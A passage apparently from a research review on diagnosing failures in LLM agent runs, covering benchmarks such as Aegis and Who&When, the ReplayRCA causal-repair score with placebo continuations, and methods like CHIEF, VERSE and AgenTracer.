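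The type of task may explain part of the difference between inserted and natural errors, because every programming failure in this test has an inserted error. Among the 68 failures of agents that use tools, the word counts and the probe did only 12.5 and 8.5 points better on inserted errors than on natural ones, and with so few runs the true differences could be zero. The failures in an engineer's own system are all natural, so the column for natural errors is more relevant to that engineer.

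The choice of metric can hide the same kind of problem. In Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, just above the 49.2% scored by blaming every agent in every run. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming everyone scored 1.5%.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they look up policies, issue refunds, correct stock records and write to customers. When an agent fails, another model reads the full record of the run. This model is told that the run failed but not why, and it has to name one step and one action to replace that step.

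The system then restores the environment to the moment before that step, checks that the restored run reproduces every earlier observation exactly, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue by itself. It does this five times. It also runs five continuations from the same step with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

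causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The placebo matters because an agent often succeeds on a second attempt without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An unadjusted score would include such successes and overstate how much the diagnosis helped.

On the refund run, with enough continuations, the scores would be:

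| Correction | Success after correction | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the rules | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| 2. Refuse the refund | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| 3. Withhold the payment | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| 4. Leave out the confirmation | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The placebo removes the part of the look-up's earlier effect of 0.70 that came from giving the agent a second chance at the approval.

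Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures averaging 66 steps. They kept only failures that happened repeatedly and that the agent rarely avoided when restarted at its first irreversible action, so the results don't cover failures caused by bad luck. Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and the lowest score was +32.3.

The differences between models are not reliable. None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for the number of tests, and when GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last at its normal setting, but when Canale and Soulis let it reason for longer, its score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have placed it fourth. The evidence does seem solid that current models can often find a single action that rescues a failed run, and that they do so well above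 the rate at which a restart succeeds.

The last-step rule does badly under this scoring. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose which step to correct and +28.1 when it had to correct the last one.

Agreeing with a label and repairing a run also proved to be different abilities. In place of a label, Canale and Soulis used the step that most of the other models chose for each failure. GPT-6 Astra agreed with that step most often, in 87% of failures, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Human labels would make the comparison more informative, since an expert might not pick the step that most models choose.

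### Why a successful repair need not identify the cause

Canale and Soulis note that their score measures whether an intervention works, and that an intervention can work at a step other than the one where the failure began. Suppose an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount may prevent the failure. Both diagnoses can score highly, although they point to different steps and would lead an engineer to different fixes.

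In one example, an agent handled a complaint about late deliveries but sent the customer an email that lacked required information. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43. After seven of these corrections, all five continuations succeeded, and after the other two, four of the five did, compared with one in five after the placebo. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent check an order again. Three in five continuations then succeeded, compared with none after the placebo. Checking the order again helped even though the email had caused the failure.

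A correction can even succeed at a step that had no part in the failure. Suppose the refund agent could cancel a payment for a few minutes after making it. Replacing the confirmation with a cancellation would then rescue the run every time and score +100 points, but only because the payment could still be cancelled at that step, not because the confirmation caused the failure. Similarly, when an agent has forgotten a task, a diagnosis can replace the final "finished" with the missing action, although the agent could have taken that action at many earlier points. In ReplayRCA, when the diagnosing model picked the final step without being told to, the correction led to success 90% of the time, mostly in failures of this sort.

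The replacement action can also bring in knowledge that the agent lacked. The agents in these failures were small models, and many of the models that corrected them were much stronger. If a strong model calculates the right refund and inserts it, the run may succeed even though the weak agent could never have calculated it. We learn little from that success about what the agent should have done with its own abilities.

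A repair can also fail when the diagnosis is right. Five of the 62 runs still failed after every model's attempted repair, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes and the test allows only one correction. An agent may also repeat the corrected mistake later. In the refund run, the look-up gets only +30 points because the agent still approves some refunds after reading the rules.

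Causal repair is a better measure than agreement with a label when an engineer wants to know where a safeguard would help. To find out which decision went wrong, the engineer also has to compare the successful corrections and check whether the original actions were mistakes.

### Reading the record or testing the diagnosis

Some judges reason about alternatives without trying them. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which divides a run into subtasks and has a language model write down what each should have achieved. CHIEF then works backwards from the failure, looks for steps that fell short, and judges whether each error began at that step or came from an earlier one. It also discards errors that the agents later corrected. The paper calls the last stage counterfactual attribution, although CHIEF doesn't rerun anything to test the alternatives.

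There is a limit to what reading can achieve. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, consider a tool call that failed because of either a timeout or wrong arguments, which need different repairs. Let λ be the probability of a timeout before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β measure how much the evidence overlaps under the two causes, with 1 meaning that it is equally likely under both and 0 that it reveals the cause. However carefully someone reads the evidence, the probability of choosing the wrong repair is then at least

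λ(1 − λ)β²

If the two causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, at least 16% of repairs will be wrong. Running a check can reduce this, provided its result depends on the cause. If ρ₁ to ρₙ are the overlaps for n checks, defined in the same way as β, the best possible decision is wrong with a probability of at most

½ × β × ρ₁ × … × ρₙ

With three checks that each have an overlap of 0.5, the figure is 5%. This result doesn't measure how ambiguous real records are. But in a test with inserted errors, a language model that read the records named the right step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

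Several methods carry out interventions. AgenTracer uses them to produce training data. According to Canale and Soulis, it replays failed runs with changes and inserts faults into others, then uses the resulting labels to train a model that reads runs without intervening. REFLECT tests a suspected step by correcting it and replaying the run. Zheng and colleagues describe DoVer as also using interventions to verify hypotheses about a failure. CausalFlow tries out corrected steps and, according to Canale and Soulis, looks for the smallest repair that rescues the run. Canale and Soulis found no earlier method of this kind that compared each repair with a placebo at the same step. Without that comparison, even the refund agent's greeting could get credit. Shah's Causal Agent Replay resamples steps instead, so it doesn't need a proposed correction.

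Testing hasn't yet produced clearly better scores on the usual benchmarks. On Who&When, the reported results are:

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-position rule | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| AgenTracer, trained on interventions | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF, which only reads | 52.0% | 29.3% |

These figures depend on more than the method. CHIEF scored 39.8% and 24.1% when Jin and colleagues ran it with a different language model. AgenTracer uses a model with only 8 billion parameters. Its inserted faults could also contain the kind of clues that Xu and Gao found.

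The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of judge with and without reruns. On TraceElephant, a judge that could only search the record found the labelled step in 30.3% of runs. One that could also restart the system to test its hypotheses found it in 33.3%, a small gain that took a lot of extra computation.

Benchmarks based on expert labels are poorly suited to measuring the benefit of testing corrections. If the expert chose the wrong step, a method that tests a correction there and finds no effect is marked wrong for rejecting that step. ReplayRCA's scoring would avoid this problem, but all 13 of its models had to answer from the record alone. The obvious next experiment is to let a model test several corrections before it answers, then score its final choice on fresh continuations so that it gets no credit for a correction that worked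 only by chance during testing.
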